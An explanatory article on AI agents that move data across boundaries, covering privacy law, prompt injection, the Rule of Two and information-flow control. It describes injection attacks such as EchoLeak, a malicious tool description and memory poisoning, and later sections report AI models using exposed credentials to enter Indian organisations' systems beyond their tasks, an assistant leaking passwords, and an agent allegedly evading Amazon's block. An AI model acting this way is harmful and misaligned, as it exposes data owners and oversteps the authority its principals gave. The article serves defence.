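# AI agents that cross data boundaries: security risks, privacy law, audit trails and incident response

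## What agents are and what counts as a data boundary

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment system. A language model is a statistical model, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to its input. Organisations use agents to write software, book travel, compile reports and answer customers. An agent usually needs access to several stores of data for this work and can move data between them, which raises questions of computer security and privacy law.

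A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also excludes chatbots with no connection to external tools from its 2026 report on agentic AI, although some people call these agents too.

### The parts of an agent

The language model does the agent's planning. It breaks a task into subtasks and directs the work on them. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) treats this role as the distinctive feature of agents, since earlier systems used a model only to generate content. The model may run on the organisation's own computers, or another company may provide it over the internet.

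Tools are the services and functions that the agent can call. Some, such as a customer database search, only fetch information. Others change something outside the agent, for example by sending a message, deleting a file or paying out money.

Working memory is what the agent stores for use in later steps or sessions. A language model has no memory of its own, so developers add one as a separate component. The AEPD describes short-term memory as covering a single run of the agent and long-term memory as lasting across sessions. Long-term memory can hold facts about a user, examples of how the agent handled earlier tasks, and rules for doing the work. When an agent "learns", as writers often put it, usually only the stored notes change and not the model, so the word can mislead.

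Logs are records of what the system did, which an organisation keeps to supervise it. They can contain the same names and messages as working memory, but the agent does not need them for its next step. The organisation also uses them to build an audit trail, a protected record that others can use to reconstruct events.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity and grant access. An agent may use an employee's login to reach that person's mail, or it may use a technical account that belongs to no particular person. Some agents get access indirectly by viewing the employee's screen and moving the cursor, so they can open whatever the employee can.

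These parts work together in a loop:

1. A user gives the agent a goal, or an event such as a new email starts it.
2. The agent's software sends the model the goal, its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory.
3. The model replies with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, for example to look up order 4471.
4. The software carries out that request with the agent's credentials.
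5. The software adds the result to the material for the model, and the loop returns to step 2. It ends when the model gives a final answer or the agent reaches a limit that its operator has set.

The fifth step matters most for privacy. Whatever a tool returns normally goes to the model, because the model needs it to choose the next action. If the model is an outside service, even the results of an internal search leave the organisation. The same step also brings in text that strangers wrote, which an agent may mistake for instructions. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection.

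### Data boundaries

A data boundary is a point where data passes to a different purpose, system, account, organisation or country, and different rules apply.

- Purpose: a shop collects an address to deliver a parcel, and its agent later uses the address to choose whom to send advertising.
- System: an agent copies a customer's payment history from the billing database into a support ticket, where other staff can read it.
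- Account: an agent opens a message with one employee's login and saves it in a folder that a whole team can open.
- Organisation: a clinic's agent sends a patient's treatment costs to the patient's insurer, a case that the AEPD uses.
- Country: a travel agent program in the EU sends a guest's details to a hotel booking service outside it. Navaie (2025), in *From Rights to Runtime*, a paper on building privacy rules into agents, uses a case of this kind.

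One transfer can cross several boundaries. A message to a foreign model service leaves the system, the organisation and the country at once. Crossing a boundary is not unlawful in itself, since clinics have good reason to send bills to insurers, but someone has to check which rules apply on the other side. For example, *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, an article from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, lists the European Commission's standard contractual clauses as one legal tool for sending personal data abroad.

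Ordinary software crosses data boundaries all the time, but it differs from agents in when somebody decides on the crossing. For example, when a program copies each day's order totals from a web shop to the accounting department, a developer has already written down which fields it reads and where it sends them. A privacy officer can inspect that list before the program first runs. Nyitray writes in *Privacy governance was not built for agents* that even with machine learning and generative AI, examining the model and mapping the data flows was difficult but manageable.

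An agent chooses many of its sources and recipients while it is running. The ICO says that traditional software typically solves a problem in a fixed way, while agents may generate different ways of reaching the same goal. Navaie notes that the data's route also changes as the agent selects different tools. According to the AEPD, if an organisation does not tightly control the agent's environment, a very small difference, such as a delay in one service's reply, can change the steps the agent takes. Two runs on the same request may therefore use different data.

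The difference is a matter of degree. An organisation can fix the main steps in advance and leave only the details to the model. The AEPD gives the example of a law firm that sets the stages of a court case by hand and lets agents work out how to complete each one. An organisation can also restrict an agent to a list of approved tools. The organisation's privacy officer then knows every place the data could go, but not which ones the agent will use on a given day.

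### The basic legal terms

The main legal text for these questions is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is a convenient common reference even outside the EU. Navaie calls it a de facto benchmark and notes that privacy laws in California, Brazil, Singapore and elsewhere share many of its principles, though they differ in scope and remedies. Under Article 3, the GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The UK has its own version, which the ICO enforces.

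Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes a name, and also an order number or a location if somebody can use it to single out a person. The data subject is the person the information is about. A University of Cambridge glossary, *GDPR*, explains processing as "doing anything with personal data", which includes reading, combining, storing and deleting.

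The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor processes the data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's documented instructions. Only organisations and people can hold these roles. The AEPD describes an agent as a means of processing. The ICO says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an organisation cannot hand its responsibility over to an agent or treat the agent as a legal entity.

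Parts of the GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on a bill to simplify the EU's data and privacy rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position is a step towards negotiations with the European Parliament and does not itself change the law. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

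### An example: the complaints agent

Suppose a company in the EU sells household goods online and uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, keeps notes in memory, calls a language-model service run by another company, and can issue refunds. The ICO reports that companies already use agents that consult several customer management systems to check whether a complaint is valid, and it names refunds as a task they could take on. The AEPD discusses a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer later ones better.

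A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and that a neighbour signed for the parcel. The agent then takes these steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email in the complaints mailbox | System: from the mail server to the agent |
| 2 | Sends the email text to the outside model service, which returns a plan | Organisation, and country if the service runs abroad |
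| 3 | Looks up the customer's orders and payments | System, and account: records that staff open with their own logins pass to the agent's technical account |
| 4 | Searches its memory for similar complaints | Purpose: notes from other customers' cases now help to decide this one |
| 5 | Sends the orders, payments and notes to the model service, which chooses a refund | Organisation again, and possibly country |
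| 6 | Instructs a payment provider to return the money | System and organisation |
| 7 | Emails the customer | Organisation: the reply leaves the company |
| 8 | Writes a note about the case into long-term memory | Purpose: from settling this complaint to handling future ones |

The customer sees only the email in step 1, the refund and the reply. Steps 2 and 5 are much less visible. The AEPD describes calls to internet services as partial outputs, which leave the system before there is a final result and which the agent's users, or even the controller, may not notice. The system's logs also store another copy of much of this material.

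Purpose is the hardest boundary to spot because the data may not move. In step 4, the notes stay inside the company and the agent. But a customer who complained last year about a broken kettle gave those details to get it replaced. Whether the agent may reuse them for another purpose depends partly on whether the company keeps separate memories for separate purposes.

The legal roles are fairly easy to assign in outline. The company is the controller because it decided to handle complaints this way. The customer is a data subject, and so is the neighbour, who has never dealt with the company but whose name was sent to the model service. The firm that runs the model is a processor as long as it handles the emails only on the company's behalf. Navaie warns that roles can change from one stage of a task to the next, and recommends mapping them step by step.

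The AEPD suggests beginning such an analysis by imagining the same job done without an agent. For a business trip, an office assistant, an outside travel agency and an agent would all look at the employee's diary and contact the same hotels, so the basic questions about purpose and necessary data have the same answers. In the complaints example, this comparison works well for steps 1, 3, 6 and 7, which a human clerk would also carry out, but less well for steps 2 and 5. A clerk can normally think about a complaint without sending the customer's file to another company, so the AEPD asks organisations to look separately at any extra processing that the agent's components cause.

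### Levels of autonomy

The company decides how much the agent does alone. The AEPD calls the level of autonomy a design decision of the controller and distinguishes four levels, which for refunds would work roughly as follows.

1. The agent proposes and the human operates. The agent recommends a refund, and an employee makes the payment.
2. The agent and the human collaborate. The agent gathers the facts and prepares the payment, while the employee judges the complaint and writes the reply.
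3. The agent operates, and the human gives advice or approval. The agent handles the whole case but waits for an employee's consent before it pays.
4. The agent operates and the human observes. The agent pays, and an employee watches and can step in.

The AEPD also points to a five-level scale proposed in a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. An agent can work at different levels for different actions, such as confirming receipt of a complaint without asking anyone but asking before it spends money.

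A low level of autonomy limits what the agent does more than what it reads. At the first level, the complaints agent opens the mailbox, searches the customer database and sends the results to the model service before an employee sees its recommendation. Most of the boundary crossings in the table therefore happen before the employee approves the refund.

### Risks that depend on configuration

According to the AEPD, when an organisation uses agents to handle personal data, more parties can become involved, the agent can draw in more data about more people, more organisations and systems can keep copies, and new purposes can appear. The agency cautions that these effects depend on the type of agent, its configuration and its safeguards, and are not inherent in the use of agents. The ICO likewise found that design choices affect how data protection law applies. Its examples of poor practice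 are all avoidable, such as connecting an agent to databases that its task does not require.

For example, if the company ran the complaints agent's language model on its own computers, the customer's file would no longer go to another organisation in steps 2 and 5. If it switched off long-term memory, steps 4 and 8 would disappear, though later answers would be somewhat worse. An agent can also reduce the spread of data. The AEPD notes that when an agent visits travel websites in an employee's place, those sites may be unable to track the employee with cookies.

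However, configuration does not give an organisation complete control. The ICO accepts that as agents become more independent, the organisations that build and deploy them will not fully control their behaviour, though they can still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. The AEPD is somewhat more optimistic, attributing unpredictable behaviour to poor control of a particular system. But it concedes that control becomes harder as the system grows more complex, and that the parts of an agent can together create weaknesses that none of them has alone.

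## How attackers can turn an agent's access against its owner

Most organisations protect their data with access control, in which a system identifies the user or program making a request, checks what that account may do, and allows or refuses the request. This keeps strangers out of a customer database, but it helps much less when a stranger can influence a program that already has access.

The complaints agent's technical account is allowed to read any customer's orders, because any customer may complain. An attacker could send a complaint whose text tricks the agent into looking up a different customer and putting that person's address in the reply. The database would return the address because the account has the right to request it, and the mail server would accept the reply because the agent sends replies all day. The address would go to the wrong person even though both systems had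 checked the account correctly.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep, a software security company, dates the incident to 1977 in its article *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which applies the idea to agents.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the file for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

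Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which it was using for a particular request. He called such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes do not work well. Tymshare could have told the compiler never to touch the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to add each new one to the list of forbidden files. Blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare did add a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without a capability for the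 billing file cannot pass one on.

Like the compiler, an agent handles material from outsiders while using its owner's credentials. Capabilities can help here too. For example, the company could give the complaints agent access to only one customer's records for the length of one case. However, Tymshare's operating system could at least identify which part of a command was a file name, while a language model has no equally clear way to separate the material it should work on from the instructions it should follow.

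### Prompt injection

An agent can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction because the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts have authority. The stranger needs no password because the agent uses its own. Prompt injection is therefore a case of the confused deputy, but it may redirect a whole task, whereas the Tymshare customer could redirect one file.

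The AEPD distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the person using the agent, who may be a legitimate user, enters the injected text. In an indirect injection, the text is in a source that the agent consults, so the user may have done nothing unusual. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible sources.

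Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policies, and people often confuse the two. Injection also covers data theft and misuse of tools (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*), so it may not break any safety policy. For example, emailing an address to a customer is ordinary work for the complaints agent, and the attack only makes it choose the wrong customer. The survey also notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

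The best-known case is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. Microsoft has since fixed it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak let an attacker extract data by indirect injection without any action by the user, so training staff not to click on suspicious links would not have prevented it. The AEPD calls this class of attack "zero click" because the agent only has to process the harmful content, such as an incoming email.

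Besides causing leaks, injection can, according to the AEPD, lead an agent to draw wrong conclusions about people, avoid controls on automated decisions, or delete data an organisation needs.

### Memory, other agents and shared components

Long-term memory can make an injection last beyond the original session. The AEPD describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in a store the agent consults, and the agent later treats it as established knowledge. A false note about refund policy could affect the complaints agent's decisions for months. An employee reviewing one of those decisions would find an ordinary email from an honest customer and no sign of the attacker.

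Chains of agents carry a similar risk. Suppose the company has one agent read and summarise emails and another make payments. An attacker who emails the company can still influence the payment agent through the summary, even though no customer can write to that agent directly. The AEPD warns that when content passes through several steps and mixes with legitimate data, later steps may treat it as reliable because its origin is no longer visible. A single agent with many connections has the same weakness, since one malicious instruction can spread from email to customer records to messaging with the user's own permissions.

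Attackers can also get in through components from other companies, including the language model, software libraries and tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard under which each tool comes with a description for the model to read. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security research group Invariant Labs, in which a malicious tool's description made an agent misuse a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool and send the user's message history to a stranger. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so approval prompts gave no protection.

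Attempts at indirect injection seem to be becoming more common. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point's detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures include attempts that may well have failed.

### How often injection succeeds

Developers test their models by placing hostile instructions in the material an agent works with and counting how often the agent carries them out. They publish many of these results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Four sets of figures from 2026 show roughly how much the results vary.

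OpenAI tests direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August results for three models, and Cross covers the October results for GPT-6 Sol. The Decoder reports two tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, which came out in July. One tested agents that use a web browser, and the other, by the security firm Gray Swan, was more general. Gray Swan also held a three-week competition in which people attacked models from several developers for prize money. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

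| Test | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct (Cross) | Hostile text from the user | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect (Cross) | Hostile text in outside content | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6, direct (TechRepublic) | Attacks on the Sol model, written by another OpenAI model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6, indirect (TechRepublic) | Hostile text in material from tools | 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the model |
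| Opus 5, browser (The Decoder) | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, general (The Decoder) | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Public competition (Gray Swan) | 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios | 8,648 of over 272,000 attempts, or about 3.2% |

The trend is downward. In Gray Swan's general test, the rate for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. Anthropic has released newer models since July. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for its November release, which again covers prompt injection in agents.

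These percentages can't be compared directly to rank the systems because the tests differ. Gray Swan's general test allows 15 attempts, while OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts. The competition excluded successful attacks that the user could have noticed. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, which depends on who attacks and what the agent can access.

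Low success rates can still matter because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would need 24 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent. In older results for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent using a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% within 24, so attacks must have been much harder in some scenarios than in others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A company should therefore look for results on agents like its own, and on repeated attacks, before it relies on an average.

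Even a score of zero successful attacks covers only the attacks in the test. Some defences that stopped every attack in their developers' tests later failed against people who adapted their methods. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that the problem persists, but OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. An organisation therefore needs a design that limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

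### The Rule of Two

The best-known design rule of this kind comes from browser security. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, follow Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*. It allows a piece of code to have at most two of these properties:

- it handles untrustworthy input, such as a web page;
- its programming language is unsafe, meaning that a mistake can corrupt the computer's memory;
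- it runs with high privilege, meaning broad access to the user's computer.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language model security, found that Chromium added the rule in 2019, although the AEPD dates it to 2021. The document's figures from March 2019 support the earlier date.

Chromium's developers expect some mistakes to remain in their code, so they remove one of the conditions that would make a mistake severe. For example, they can run the code that opens an image in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system with few privileges. A malicious image may still take over that code, but can then do little with it.

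Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this reasoning to agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes that an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

This list has no equivalent of the unsafe programming language. A browser developer can switch to a safer language, but Meta regards prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models, so an agent's developer has no safe model to switch to. The developer can still control the agent's input, access to data and power to act.

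To steal data through an agent, an attacker has to get text to the agent, the agent has to have access to something worth stealing, and the stolen data has to leave. If the developer blocks any of these steps, the theft fails even when the model has accepted the attacker's instruction. In Meta's view, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what an agent does if it needs all three properties.

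The AEPD adopts the rule as a minimum threshold and illustrates it with an agent that answers email automatically. The agent accepts messages that may contain attacks. It has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems. It can also act alone by sending replies, changing its long-term memory, or copying sensitive information into other stores in the organisation. The agency concludes that an organisation should not allow this combination, and accepts at most the following pairs.

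**Untrusted input and sensitive data.** The agent may read any message and consult the user's files, but none of its actions may take effect without human supervision. In practice, it writes a draft, and the employee checks and sends it.

An agent may consult sensitive files and reply automatically only if the organisation can guarantee the integrity and security of the information it works with. Meta's version of this rule limits the agent to email from trusted senders, such as close friends. This is weaker than a guarantee because an attacker may take over a friend's account.

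An agent may act automatically on untrusted input only if it has no access to sensitive information or personal data. For example, it could use a public web page to answer questions about opening hours. An email usually contains its sender's name and address, which are personal data, so the AEPD's condition, read literally, bars almost any email agent from acting automatically on untrusted input.

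The complaints agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, opens customer records, and sends refunds and replies. It needs the emails and records to do its job, so the company would probably keep those two and have an employee approve refunds and replies. The company would also need to stop the agent from writing to long-term memory by itself, because the AEPD counts that as an automatic action.

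An agent can switch to a different pair during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data. The software then permanently disables the agent's outside communication before giving it access to internal systems.

### What the Rule of Two does not cover

The rule deals only with attacks. The AEPD describes it as a minimum focused on cybersecurity and lists other matters an organisation must still examine, such as whether the agent's information is complete and up to date, and whether the agent uses more personal data than necessary. An agent can also make mistakes without any hostile input, such as deleting the wrong records. Meta says the rule should supplement least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

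An attacker can also do harm through an agent with only two of the properties. If the complaints agent can only read and draft, a hostile email may still distort its summary of a case, which may lead the employee to reject an honest complaint. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer. An agent that can send messages but has no private data could still spam thousands of people.

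An agent's memory also weakens the rule, because Meta applies it to one session at a time. An agent may save notes during a session with untrusted input, then read them in a later session that has access to private data. Developers therefore need to treat such notes as untrusted input, even though they come from the company's own system.

Human approval is probably the weakest safeguard in practice. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. The AEPD says that trust in the system and a lack of information can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's proposal without enough scrutiny. Workload adds to the problem. If an employee has to approve 300 refunds a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks would take ten hours, so the employee will have to skip some.

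The company can require fewer approvals, for example by paying small refunds automatically when they go back to the card used for the order. It can also show the employee the recipient and the original email instead of only the agent's summary. But Meta expects the rule to fit some uses poorly, such as agents that run in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The AEPD says an organisation should not blame the person who supervises an agent for faults in the agent's design.

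### Information-flow control

Under the Rule of Two, an agent as a whole either has access to sensitive data or does not. Information-flow control, an older security technique, instead tracks individual pieces of data. Each piece carries a label listing who may receive it. When a program combines several pieces, the result's label lists only the recipients allowed by all of the original labels. Before sending data out, the software checks its label and blocks the transfer if the recipient is not listed.

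In the complaints agent, the labels could look like this.

| Data | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| The customer's email about the lamp | Company, model service, customer |
| That customer's orders and deliveries | Company, model service, customer, parcel carrier |
| Notes on other customers' complaints | Company, model service |

If R₁ and R₂ are the recipient lists for the first two items, a text based on both items may go only to the recipients on both lists (R₁ ∩ R₂): the company, the model service and the customer. The agent can therefore email the customer a reply based on the email and the orders, but cannot send that text to the carrier.

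Suppose a hostile email misleads the agent into adding details from other customers' complaints. To get them, the agent has to read the notes, which shrinks the permitted recipients of its next draft to R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃. That leaves only the company and the model service, so the software blocks the email to the customer. The block works even if the software does not recognise the attack and the hostile text fools the model, because the model cannot change the labels.

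The same rule blocks legitimate replies. Once the agent has searched its memory for similar complaints, as it normally does, even the sentence "We have refunded your lamp" carries the strict label. The software cannot determine which parts of the input the model used, so it must treat all of them as used. In a long task, nearly every output can end up with a label that prevents it from being sent.

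To deal with this, the company can write the reply in a separate session that never sees the notes. It can also have an employee release blocked replies, though this brings back the problem of routine approval. Or it could replace the notes with a short written policy that contains no personal data and that customers may see. This last option is probably the best for ordinary complaints, but somebody has to write the policy and keep it up to date.

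To stop a false refund, the company needs integrity labels, which record whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. Labels that only list recipients would not stop it, because a refund need not reveal any secret. As with recipient labels, the strictest integrity label applies, so an amount that the model chose after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted, and the payment tool rejects it. A fixed program can instead take the price from the order record and leave the model to propose only whether to refund it. An employee then approves the proposal. If the employee approves a false refund by mistake, the company loses at most the price of the lamp.

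Integrity labels address the weakness in Hardy's story, in which a customer's input decided where the compiler used Tymshare's authority. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks and shows how it relates to information-flow integrity.

The technique depends on correct labels. A database column of addresses is easy to label, but an email may mention a neighbour, an illness and an order number in one paragraph. If the company gives the whole email one label, that label may be too strict for the order number or too loose for the illness. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tracking the source of retrieved material as one of the field's open problems. They also warn that separate defences rarely combine well, so a company that adds labels to an agent with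 approval steps and input filters has to test the whole system.

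## When an agent's access exceeds its authorisation

An agent can read records it has no business reading even when nobody attacks it. It may look in more places than the task needs, or use a password that it comes across while looking for something else. People often describe these cases by saying that the agent had too much "access", but that word can mean three things:

- Technical reach: everything the agent can open with the connections, files and credentials available to it, whether or not anyone intended this.
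- Account permission: what the access-control system allows the agent's own account to do.
- Task authorisation: what the person or organisation that set the task has entitled the agent to do for it.

Suppose an employee saved the password for the payroll database in a settings file on the server that runs the complaints agent. If the agent opens the file and uses the password, the database will accept the login. The agent can therefore access payroll records that its own account has no permission to read.

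The agent's account has permission to read every customer's orders, but the complaint about the broken lamp gives the agent a reason to open only one customer's record. If it also reads 200 other customers' orders to find out how often lamps break, the database will allow every query, but the agent will have exceeded its task authorisation.

A task can also authorise something that the agent's account doesn't allow. For example, a manager may tell the agent to check the parcel carrier's proof of delivery before anyone has given it a login for the carrier's website. The agent should stop and ask for a login. If it looks for another way to finish the job, it may find and use somebody else's password.

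Access-control software enforces only what the agent's account is permitted to do. The company may not know everything the agent can reach, because it has no list of forgotten passwords. The limits of the task may exist only in a sentence such as "deal with this complaint", and a database can't check queries against that. When an agent oversteps its task, the records may therefore show only successful, permitted queries.

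### The incidents in India

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described real cases of this kind in advisory CIAD-2026-0049 of 15 October 2026, which it rated critical. The advisory covers two categories of incident that are easy to confuse because in both, AI agents entered Indian organisations' systems without permission.

One category came from AI companies' own research and testing. Several developers of AI models told CERT-In that their models had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings that were exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with overly broad permissions. (A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program can take on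 when it uses a cloud provider's services.)

CERT-In says that in these cases the models went beyond what their assigned tasks authorised. The credentials gave the agents technical access, but nobody had assigned them this work. Even an explicit instruction to read the records would not have made the access legitimate, because an AI developer cannot authorise anyone to enter another organisation's database.

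None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case, the developer found the incident in an internal review and then disclosed it. This is worrying, but victims may notice such access in other cases. CERT-In learned of these incidents from the developers, so they would not include a case where an organisation spotted a strange login and blocked it without learning that an agent was responsible. Voluntary disclosures also cannot show how many incidents the developers missed or did not report.

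The other category is attacks by criminals. In its own investigations, CERT-In found a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations that used publicly available agent tools built for security testing. It observed many deployments of these tools in several countries, some under new names. The tools cut the time between first entry and final impact from days to a few hours. Several agents could also work in parallel for hours or days towards the attackers' goals. When victims did not fully repair their systems, attackers struck again within days, on a larger scale.

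*What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) describes India's disclosure as the country's first of a cyber incident in which the attacker was an AI agent rather than a person. That description suits the evaluation cases better than the criminal campaign, in which people deliberately used agents for profit. The difference affects prevention because an AI developer can restrict its own tests, for example by blocking internet access or limiting it to approved addresses, but has much less control over criminals who run open-source tools on their own computers.

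### Whether conventional weaknesses mean a conventional risk

According to CERT-In, the root weaknesses in all the recent agent incidents it observed were conventional. One reading is that agents add nothing new. Anyone who finds a password in a public code repository can use it, and security staff have long known to remove and replace such passwords and to narrow the permissions of cloud roles. An organisation that had done this would have closed these routes to both agents and people. On this reading, it should spend its money on overdue repairs before it buys special defences against AI.

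The other reading is that agents make the same weaknesses more dangerous, most clearly because they act faster. Suppose a company checks its login records once a day and intrusions start at random times. An intruder who needs three days to do damage will be in the system during three checks, while one who needs three hours has only a one-in-eight chance (3/24) of being there during a check. With the same weakness and the same defences, the company is much less likely to stop the faster intruder. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (May 2026) states that, as attacks get faster, the length of time weak credentials and badly configured systems stay exposed becomes a critical risk factor.

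In the evaluation cases, CERT-In observed agents that re-derived the same exposed credential and reused it in separate operations. If an agent can work out a credential again from exposed material, its developer can't solve the problem just by ending the session or clearing the agent's memory. The organisation that owns the credential has to revoke it, but in these cases that organisation did not know about the first use until the developer reported it.

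An incomplete repair leaves a weakness that a persistent attacker can find on the next attempt. A human attacker who loses access may give up because searching again takes time. Agents reduce that time, which may help explain the repeat attacks, although criminals returned to badly repaired systems long before they had agents.

Both readings are probably right. Conventional repairs would have removed the causes of these incidents, but organisations now have less time to make those repairs. The evidence on speed is still limited, because the fall from days to hours comes from the criminal campaign and not from the evaluation cases. Automated attacks were also fast decades ago, when computer worms could spread within minutes. But a worm usually exploited a few weaknesses that its author had chosen in advance, while an agent can adapt its next step to what it finds.

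### Workplace agents that expose secrets

Agents can also expose secrets during ordinary office work. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on a coding assistant that read all the variables on a computer when it could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. These variables are settings that programs use, and they often include passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files and leaked passwords for live systems and tokens for human resources systems.

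TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout, so NordLayer probably supplied the evidence. NordLayer sells security products, so it benefits from publicity about leaks. The assistant's "confession" is also weak evidence by itself, because a language model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of its earlier steps. A log of the files the assistant opened would be much better evidence.

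Suppose the complaints agent needs the web address of the refund service and opens a settings file with 50 entries, one of which is the payroll password. All 50 entries go to the outside model service, and the agent's logs may contain another copy. No attacker has used prompt injection, and the agent may never try to log in to the payroll system. The company should still replace the password, because it no longer knows who can read it.

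Warnings are not a reliable solution. Udinmwen reports that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which fits a leak that continued over ten sessions. The company can instead give the agent a tool that returns only the setting requested. It can also keep passwords in a separate store and have ordinary software add them to login requests, so the agent can use an account without the model receiving its password. This protects the password but does not limit what the agent does after logging in.

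### When the user agrees and the site does not

So far, the agent's user and the owner of the data have mostly been the same company. But consumers increasingly send agents to companies' websites. A customer may allow an agent to use their account even though the company that runs the site forbids it. A US court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns this situation.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using its agents in the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November, alleging that it had introduced a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity had released, within 24 hours, a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity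 over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported its case. Jones Day's lawyers explain on Mondaq that the decision allows a platform to withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026, a district court followed this decision and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district court did not accept the users' permission as a substitute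 for Amazon's.

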